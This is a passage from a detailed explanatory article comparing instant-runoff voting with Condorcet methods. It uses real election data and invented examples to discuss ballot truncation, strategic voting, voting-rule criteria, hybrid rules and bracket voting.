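A researcher with only the one-ranking ballots would miss the failure and conclude that B, the IRV winner, was also the Condorcet winner. The fuller ballots show that voters prefer A to B by 312 to 188. If every voter in every election ranked only one candidate, the measured failure rate would be zero, whatever voters thought of the other candidates.

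Real truncation is less extreme, but the survey-based simulations showed that it can also make a centrist lose contests they would win on complete ballots. The Condorcet winner on the ballots may therefore differ from the one under voters' full preferences. Counts of real failures measure only how often IRV misses the Condorcet winner on the ballots.

### The rule for unranked candidates

Dickerson and colleagues prefer the usual convention, which treats unranked candidates as tied for last, because it uses only the information voters provided. They note that election offices process ballots the same way. In a close election, another convention can give a different Condorcet winner.

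As an example, the table compares the usual convention with two alternatives for the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 race. One alternative drops every ballot that ranks only one of the three leading candidates. The other, used by McCune and Wilson, completes those ballots in proportion to fuller ballots with the same first choice.

| Contest | Unranked candidates tied for last | Single-choice ballots dropped | Single-choice ballots completed |
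|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worlobah against Arab | 4,056–4,037 | 3,564–2,465 | 4,545–4,370 |
| Arab against Gordon | 4,324–4,099 | 2,752–3,277 | 4,548–4,367 |
| Gordon against Worlobah | 3,708–3,635 | 2,886–3,143 | 4,566–4,349 |
| Condorcet winner | None | Worlobah | None |

Dropping the single-choice ballots breaks the cycle and makes the actual winner, Worlobah, the Condorcet winner. But this discards 2,886 voters' ballots, including 1,572 from voters who preferred Arab to both rivals. Filling in the missing rankings keeps those ballots but requires guessing the voters' other preferences.

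Among the three leading candidates, Worlobah, Gordon and Arab, 492 voters ranked only Worlobah. If at least 359 of them preferred Gordon to Arab, Gordon was the voters' Condorcet winner, and IRV failed by eliminating Gordon before the final round. Some of these voters may have had no room to rank Gordon or Arab, because the ballot allowed only three rankings for five candidates.

Completing ballots also changes how often other anomalies appear. In 401 American elections, McCune and Wilson found two in which IRV elected the candidate who came last under the Bucklin rule. When they completed the ballots, they found nine. In 325 Australian elections, the number rose from zero to 11. This is evidence that truncation can hide some of the anomalies that simulations with complete ballots predict, although these anomalies are not Condorcet failures and Bucklin is especially sensitive to second choices.

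### Candidates who never run

Ballots include only the people who chose to run, and that choice can depend on the voting rule. Economists call this strategic candidacy. A rule is candidate stable if, when everyone is running, no candidate can get a result they prefer by dropping out.

*New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013) describes a theorem by Dutta and colleagues that rules this out for any reasonable voting rule. A rule that always elects a candidate whom all voters rank first can be candidate stable only if a single voter dictates the result. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that the theorem allows any preferences, as long as candidates like their own victory best. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) explains that the theorem also assumes the candidates are not voters.

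Neither IRV nor a Condorcet method is candidate stable, but they give candidates reasons to withdraw in different elections. If there is a Condorcet winner, a losing candidate's withdrawal can't change the result under a Condorcet method, because the Condorcet winner still beats everyone left. Under IRV, it can change the result, as Palin's withdrawal would have in Alaska's August 2022 election.

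A party that expects such a result has a reason to keep one of its candidates out of the race. A centrist who expects early elimination may decide not to run. Either decision would reduce the number of recorded failures without making IRV better at handling three-way races. Simulations that choose candidates at random still include these races, so they would predict more failures than real elections produce.

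This explanation is plausible but still conjecture, since ballots don't record people who stayed out of the race. The evidence on competition doesn't clearly support it. *Simpler Than You Think* found that average margins of victory under IRV were 31 percent smaller in New York and 42 percent smaller in Alaska than in earlier plurality elections. Closer races would probably produce more failures, though the comparison doesn't show that IRV caused the change.

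Recounts have the same problem in reverse, and the possible effects are also conjectural. A Condorcet method might attract centrists who would not run under IRV, or persuade other candidates to move toward the center. McCune and colleagues suggest that candidates might become so similar that cycles grow more common, or that a third or fourth candidate would see little reason to enter.

### Voters who would rank differently

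Recounting IRV ballots shows who wins the pairwise contests on those ballots, but not who would have won if voters had known a Condorcet method would be used.

There is some evidence that IRV ballots are mostly sincere. Graham-Squire and McCune found only six elections among 182 in which voters could have elected a candidate they preferred to the winner by moving that candidate to first place. Even in those elections, the tactic could be hard to use. In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, it would have worked only if between 14,792 and 26,481 of Bunney's supporters had switched to Goings. Fewer switches would not have saved Goings from elimination, and more would have eliminated Bunney and still let McCarthy win.

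Voters may have different incentives under a Condorcet method, where lower rankings can count even while their favorite is still in the race. If 8,443 of the Alaskans who ranked Palin first and Begich second in August 2022 had marked only Palin, Begich would have lost to Peltola head-to-head by one vote. Peltola would then have been the Condorcet winner as well as the IRV winner, and the election, now the best-known recent failure, would not have been recorded as one.

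According to McCune and colleagues, Palin urged her supporters to mark only her, and 36 percent did so. It is unknown how many voters would follow such advice if it could help their favorite win.

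## What a rule gives up by always electing the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet method would have changed the results in Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022, but in few other public elections that researchers have checked. Voters would lose IRV's guarantee that ranking a second choice can't hurt their first choice. The other criteria that theorists fault Condorcet methods for failing are ones IRV fails too.

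| Criterion | Requirement | IRV | Condorcet methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later-no-harm | Ranking a further candidate never hurts one ranked higher | Passes | All fail |
| Participation | Voters never get a worse result by turning out | Fails | All fail with four or more candidates |
| Reinforcement | A candidate who wins two districts separately also wins them combined | Fails | All fail |
| Monotonicity | Moving the winner up on some ballots never makes that candidate lose | Fails | Some pass |

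A rule fails a criterion if it breaks the requirement in even one possible election, so the table doesn't show how often failures happen.

### Later-no-harm

Under IRV, a ballot counts only for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Officials don't use a voter's second choice until the first choice is eliminated, so the second choice can't affect whether the first choice wins. This is also why IRV can eliminate a candidate who is nearly everyone's second choice.

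No Condorcet method can offer the same guarantee, as this invented election with 75 voters shows:

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 14 | A | – | – |
| 15 | B | – | – |
| 16 | C | – | – |
| 10 | A | C | B |
| 10 | B | A | C |
| 10 | C | B | A |

B beats A by 35 to 24, A beats C by 34 to 26, and C beats B by 36 to 25. Because of this cycle, a Condorcet method could elect any of the three. Whichever it elects, that candidate's own supporters could cause a defeat by adding a second choice:

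| Winner | Change to the ballots | Effect | New Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 14 voters who ranked only A add B | B now beats C, 39–36 | B |
| B | The 15 voters who ranked only B add C | C now beats A, 41–34 | C |
| C | The 16 voters who ranked only C add A | A now beats B, 40–35 | A |

In each row, the added candidate already beat the original winner and now also beats the third candidate, so every Condorcet method must elect the added candidate. IRV elects C on the original ballots and still elects C if the 16 voters add A.

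### Participation

Suppose X is going to win, and then more voters turn out who all rank X above Y. Their ballots shouldn't change the winner from X to Y. When they do, theorists call it a no-show paradox, because those voters would have done better by staying home. IRV can produce this paradox with only three candidates, as happened with Palin's supporters in Alaska.

With three candidates and complete ballots, some Condorcet methods avoid the paradox, including minimax. With four or more, none can. The economist Hervé Moulin proved this in 1988, using an electorate that starts with 15 voters:

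| Ballots | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | D | B | C |
| 3 | A | D | C | B |
| 5 | D | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | C | A | D |

Assume that some Condorcet method satisfies participation. If it elects a candidate here, it must still elect that candidate after more voters arrive who rank the candidate first. This rules out three of the four:

| Supposed winner | Extra voters | Condorcet winner after they arrive |
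|---|---|---|
| D | 4 who rank D, A, B, C | A |
| B | 6 who rank B, D, A, C | D |
| C | 6 who rank C, D, A, B | D |

In the first row, for example, A originally beats D by 10 to 5 and loses to B and C by 9 to 6. After the four extra ballots, A beats all three by 10 to 9. The method must then elect A, although the extra voters put D first.

So the method must elect A on the original 15 ballots. Now add four voters who rank the candidates C, A, B, D. They prefer A to both B and D, so participation allows only A or C to win. The same test rules out both:

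| Supposed winner | Extra voters | Condorcet winner after they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 who rank A, C, B, D | C |
| C | 4 who rank C, B, A, D | B |

No candidate can win these 19 ballots without breaking the assumption, so no such method exists.

A Condorcet method can violate participation only if there is no Condorcet winner before the extra voters arrive or none afterward. If X is the Condorcet winner before, X beats Y, and adding voters who prefer X to Y widens that lead, so Y can't be the Condorcet winner afterward. Since public elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner, these violations should be rare. IRV can violate participation even when the same candidate is the Condorcet winner both before and after, as Begich was.

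### Reinforcement

A candidate who wins in the north of a city and also in the rest of it should win the whole city. This example builds on Foley and Maskin's cycle, treating its percentages as 100 voters and adding a second district of 50:

| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| x, y, z | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| y, z, x | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| z, x, y | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| x, z, y | 0 | 30 | 30 |

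IRV and minimax both elect x in each district. In the combined electorate, z beats x by 85 to 65 and y by 81 to 69, so minimax elects z. IRV also elects z, after eliminating y.

Another Condorcet method might elect y or z in District 1, but a different District 2 would then cause the same problem. If the method elects y, let 30 voters in District 2 rank y, x, z and 20 rank x, y, z. Then y wins both districts, but x is the Condorcet winner overall. If it elects z, let 30 rank z, y, x and 20 rank y, z, x. Then z wins both districts, but y is the Condorcet winner overall. So no Condorcet method can guarantee that a candidate who wins both districts also wins overall, as Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978.

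According to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, essentially the only reasonable rules that pass are positional scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, as plurality and the Borda count do.

The same paper looks for IRV failures in 416 real elections, each reduced to its last three candidates. In 103 of them (25 percent), the researchers could divide the ballots into two groups that would each have elected the same losing candidate. Most of these divisions are artificial, since they may group voters who have nothing else in common. When the researchers kept each precinct whole, they found a failure in nine of 304 elections (3 percent).

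One of the nine was the 2022 school board race in Oakland's District 4. Nick Resnick lost, but he would have won both the two northernmost precincts and the rest of the district if they had been counted separately. In Alaska's August 2022 election, there are hundreds of ways to divide the state's House districts into two groups, each of which Begich would have won.

If the same candidate is the Condorcet winner in two districts, that candidate also beats every rival when the ballots are combined. A Condorcet method can therefore elect one candidate in both districts and another in the combined count only if at least one district has no Condorcet winner. This limit does not apply to IRV. In a 2023 Minneapolis council race, the winner led on first preferences and was also the Condorcet winner, but the ballots can be divided so that the runner-up wins both parts under IRV.

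Reinforcement also matters for counting. Under IRV, precincts can't report only their winners or first-preference totals, so officials must collect the full rankings in one place. Pairwise totals are easier to combine because officials can add up each precinct's votes for A over B. Those totals are enough to find the minimax winner, even though minimax fails reinforcement.

### Monotonicity

Under IRV, gaining support can make a winner lose, as the Burlington ballots showed. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from Alaska. If 5,164 of Palin's supporters had ranked Peltola first instead, Palin would have finished one vote behind Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round.

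The example depends on which of Palin's supporters switch. It works if those who switch had all ranked only Palin. If they had all ranked Begich second, Begich would lose 5,164 votes in the final round, and Peltola would still win. If some had ranked Begich second and the rest only Palin, the example works only if the first group numbers no more than about 3,200.

Minimax passes the test because moving the winner up on a ballot can't worsen any of that candidate's pairwise results, so the winner's worst defeat can't get larger. The rivals' contests with one another don't change, and their results against the winner can't improve, so their worst defeats can't get smaller. The winner therefore still has the smallest worst defeat.

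With four or more candidates, however, minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, which IRV never does. Suppose three candidates beat one another in a cycle by wide margins, and all three narrowly beat a fourth. Minimax elects the fourth candidate, who loses every contest but whose worst defeat is the smallest.

### Resistance to strategy

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more candidates, every rule that always picks a winner from the ballots sometimes rewards insincere voting, unless one voter decides every result or some candidates can never win. Researchers therefore compare how often each rule does so.

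In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman tested 54 rules on three-candidate elections. They called an election vulnerable if the voters who preferred some losing candidate to the winner could have elected that candidate by changing their ballots, while everyone else voted sincerely.

They generated elections in six ways. Two used surveys in which Germans and Americans rated politicians, and the others used impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial models with one and eight dimensions. The German surveys produced the most elections, 126,637 in all:

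| Rule | Share of elections not vulnerable |
|---|---:|
| IRV | 98.0% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 98.0% |
| Minimax | 84.6% |
| Baldwin | 84.4% |
| Plurality | 77.5% |
| Black | 76.9% |
| Coombs | 65.7% |
| Borda | 62.3% |

Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the IRV winner. Condorcet-Hare and IRV were the most resistant rules overall, apart from choosing one random voter's favorite, but another Condorcet method did better in the one-dimensional spatial model.

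When voters were sincere, most of these rules gave similar results. In the German data, all of them except plurality elected the candidate with the highest total rating about 94 to 95 percent of the time, and plurality did so 90 percent of the time.

Green-Armytage and colleagues also prove that adding a Condorcet check to IRV can't make an election vulnerable to strategic voting if it wasn't already. Suppose IRV elects A and no group of voters can get a result they prefer by changing their ballots. Then no majority prefers another candidate to A, because that majority could elect that candidate by ranking them first. Apart from exact ties, A is therefore the Condorcet winner and also wins under Condorcet-Hare.

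Voters who prefer B to A, the Condorcet winner, are a minority and already rank B above A, so they can't make B beat A head to head. At most they can create a cycle. IRV then decides the result, and these voters had no way to elect B under IRV.

Whenever IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner, the election is vulnerable to strategic voting. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the IRV winner and could elect the Condorcet winner by ranking them first.

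These percentages measure opportunities for strategic voting. Green-Armytage and colleagues leave open the separate, harder question of how often people actually vote strategically. A group may need thousands of members and accurate polling to use its opportunity, and its opponents may respond. The researchers tested only three-candidate races, though they cite earlier evidence that the ranking of voting rules changes little with more candidates.

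### How a Condorcet-IRV hybrid works

Condorcet-Hare takes its second name from Thomas Hare, whose name academics also use for IRV. Officials count it as follows:

1. Use the ranked ballots to decide every pairwise contest.
2. If one candidate beats all the others, elect that candidate.
3. If not, count the same ballots under IRV and elect the IRV winner.

Other hybrids work slightly differently, but they all elect the same winner when there are three candidates.

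The hybrid never elects a Condorcet loser, and it always elects the candidate with a majority of first preferences, if there is one. But it gives up IRV's guarantee that a voter's lower rankings can neither hurt nor help a candidate the voter ranked higher. The Alaska ballots show both effects.

Condorcet-Hare would have elected Begich. But if about 37,600 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had ranked only Peltola, Begich would have narrowly lost to Palin head-to-head. That would have created a cycle, which Condorcet-Hare resolves with IRV, and Peltola would have won. So under Condorcet-Hare, these voters would have made their favorite lose by ranking Begich second.

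They could also have helped Peltola by ranking Palin second and Begich last, and only about 18,800 of them would have had to. Theorists call this tactic burying. IRV gives voters no reason to bury a rival, since their lower rankings can't help their favorite. It is vulnerable instead to compromising, in which voters abandon their favorite to elect a second choice, as Palin's supporters could have done for Begich.

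The hybrid also fails monotonicity. In the Minneapolis cycle described earlier, IRV and Condorcet-Hare both elect Worlobah. If 437 of the 756 voters who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had reversed the two, Arab would have dropped one vote behind Gordon and into last place. The cycle would have remained, and both rules would have elected Gordon, so Worlobah would have lost because of the added first preferences.

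### When campaigns encourage burying

A central objection to Condorcet methods in FairVote's *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet* is burying, in which voters rank a rival lower than they sincerely would. If one campaign tells its supporters to bury a rival, the rival's campaign may do the same, and both may lose to a candidate whom few people want. IRV might then elect the true Condorcet winner more often than a Condorcet method would.

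Suppose 46 voters prefer A, then B, then C; 44 prefer B, then A, then C; and 10 prefer C, then A, then B. A is the true Condorcet winner, and 90 of the 100 voters like C least.

| Who buries their main rival | Condorcet winner on the ballots | IRV | Condorcet-Hare | Black's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | A | A | A |
| B's supporters | None | A | A | B |
| A's and B's supporters | C | A | C | C |

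If only B's supporters bury A, they create a cycle, and whether the tactic works depends on how the method resolves it. If A's supporters also bury B, C beats A by 54 to 46 and B by 56 to 44. Every Condorcet method must then elect C, however it resolves cycles.

This is an extreme case in which every supporter of A and B follows the tactic. Both groups end up with their last choice, which gives them a strong reason to avoid the tactic. No public election has tested how far campaigns would go in using it.

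Foley and Maskin favor a method designed to stop one side from gaining by burying. They give each candidate a diversity score, which is the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, counting only rankings cast by at least 4 percent of voters. If there is no Condorcet winner, officials repeatedly drop the candidate with the lowest score, using first preferences to break ties, until one remaining candidate beats each of the others.

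Moderates should score well, because their supporters are likely to disagree about which rival comes second. In Foley and Maskin's rounded version of the Alaska ballots, Peltola supporters making up 12 percent of the electorate bury Begich. Peltola would then win under Black's method, but under the diversity rule officials would drop Palin, and Begich would beat Peltola by 46 to 43 percent.

Foley and Maskin report that the rule would have resisted strategy in all 100 state and federal races with at least three candidates in Alaska and Maine. But they chose the 4 percent cutoff using data from those two states, so elections elsewhere would be a better test.

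### The case for the Condorcet winner

Foley and Maskin defend Condorcet voting with three principles and an invented election:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 25% | Purple | Red | Blue |
| 30% | Blue | Purple | Red |

IRV eliminates Purple and elects Red. The first objection to this result is that 55 percent of voters prefer Purple to Red, so it goes against the will of the majority. The second is that Purple is a compromise between the two extremes.

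Foley and Maskin's third principle is that the choice between two serious candidates shouldn't depend on how voters rank someone else. Suppose the 30 percent who rank Blue first move Blue to last place. Purple then has 55 percent of first preferences and wins under any reasonable rule. No voter has changed how they rank Purple against Red, so they conclude that Purple should have won the original election too.

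When there is a Condorcet winner, the majority argument is the strongest of the three, because if anyone else wins, a majority would prefer the Condorcet winner. The compromise argument depends more on the election, since the Condorcet winner may not be a moderate when voters care about several issues. The third principle, that removing a losing candidate should not change the winner, is also limited, because Condorcet methods can violate it too when candidates form a cycle.

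### The core support defense of IRV

Hyman and colleagues, two of whom work for FairVote, reply that IRV follows a different idea of majority rule. They argue that some voters shouldn't have a say in some pairwise contests.

Their core support criterion compares each candidate with those who finish lower in the IRV count. The comparison between X and a lower finisher Y excludes any ballot that ranks both below another candidate who finished above Y. In Alaska, the comparison between Peltola and Begich therefore excludes everyone who ranked Palin first. Peltola wins it by 75,799 to 53,810, although Begich wins when all ballots count.

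Hyman and colleagues base this on freedom of association, which lets a party's members choose their candidate without outsiders taking part. By that reasoning, Peltola's mostly Democratic supporters shouldn't decide between the two Republicans, and supporters of Donald Trump, who mostly backed Palin, shouldn't interfere in a choice made by voters who opposed him.

A serious weakness of this defense is that the criterion restates IRV, which is why only IRV satisfies it. Under the criterion, the candidate who finishes last must lose to each other candidate when only the ballots that rank one of the two first are counted. That is the candidate with the fewest first preferences, whom IRV eliminates. Removing that candidate and repeating the argument gives the whole IRV count. The criterion therefore shows which votes IRV ignores but gives no independent reason to ignore them.

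That reason would have to come from the appeal to free association, which fits a party primary better than a general election. Whoever won the seat would represent Palin's supporters, so they had as much interest as anyone in the choice between Begich and Peltola. Hyman and colleagues accept that the argument depends on political context and what a society considers appropriate. They defend IRV for some elections, including Alaska's, and don't argue that a Condorcet winner should never win.

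They also reject Foley and Maskin's third principle as a test of IRV. In their view, Palin was a major candidate whose presence properly affected the result, so she was not irrelevant.

A simpler version of the defense is that first preferences deserve extra weight because they may reflect stronger or better-informed support. Ranked ballots don't record how strong or well informed a preference is, so a second choice may be a candidate the voter likes almost as much as the first, or one the voter barely knows.

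### Practical objections and replies

Some legal critics of Condorcet methods object more to the evidence than to the principle. They argue that it is unfair to compare IRV's record with the predicted performance of an untested rule, because the predictions assume that voters, candidates and parties will behave in convenient ways. If voters bury rivals or leave candidates unranked, a Condorcet method may not elect the candidate a majority really prefers, and it might even elect someone most voters oppose, as in the burying example.

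These critics also think the debate focuses too much on mathematical criteria and too little on parties, campaigns and governing. They would test Condorcet methods in private organizations and then in cities before using them for state or federal office.

Foley and Maskin acknowledge that they don't know how serious strategic voting would be, or whether voters would embrace the system once they understood it. But they want states to start experimenting, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much evidence states need before trying it.

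They also argue that changing the rule could matter even if the two rules nearly always agree on existing ballots, because those ballots leave out centrists who stayed out of races they expected to lose. Their example is Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio who retired in 2022. They guess that if Portman had run as an independent, first preferences would have been 46 percent for the Republican JD Vance, 38 percent for the Democrat Tim Ryan and 16 percent for Portman. IRV would then have eliminated Portman, even though he would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40 in head-to-head contests.

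Foley and Maskin call these figures an educated guess, so the figures illustrate the argument but don't test it. The critics' complaint about hypothetical behavior also applies here.

### Bracket voting

Condorcet methods are harder to explain than IRV partly because most need a second procedure for cycles. Foley, in *Bracket Voting*, proposes a method that avoids this by copying sports tournaments. It is designed for elections with four finalists, such as Alaska's:

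1. Rank the finalists by their votes in the primary. This gives each a seed, from first to fourth.
2. Pair the first seed with the fourth, and the second with the third.
3. Use the ranked ballots to decide both semifinals. In each, the candidate whom more voters rank higher advances.
4. Decide the final between the two semifinal winners in the same way, using the same ballots.

A Condorcet winner beats every opponent, so it wins from any position in the bracket. If there is no Condorcet winner, the bracket still produces a result without another procedure. The bracket can't elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner has to beat two opponents.

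Foley also describes a version without ranked ballots. Voters would choose one candidate in each semifinal in September, then choose between the two winners in November. To avoid a third round of voting, the four semifinal places could go to the candidates who collect the most signatures, or to the nominees of the four parties with the most registered voters.

Bracket voting passes monotonicity if the seeds stay fixed. Moving the winner up on some ballots can only help that candidate in their own contests, and it doesn't change who wins the other semifinal. Like every Condorcet method, bracket voting fails later-no-harm, participation and reinforcement.

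Its main drawback is that the seeds decide the winner when there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D.

| D's semifinal opponent | Other semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

Whoever faces D in the semifinal wins the election. If D is the fourth seed, the winner is the candidate who led the primary. Foley argues that voters would accept this because they already accept it in sports, where a champion doesn't have to beat the loser of the other semifinal. Whether voters would accept it in an election is untested, but cycles are rare enough that the question would seldom come up.
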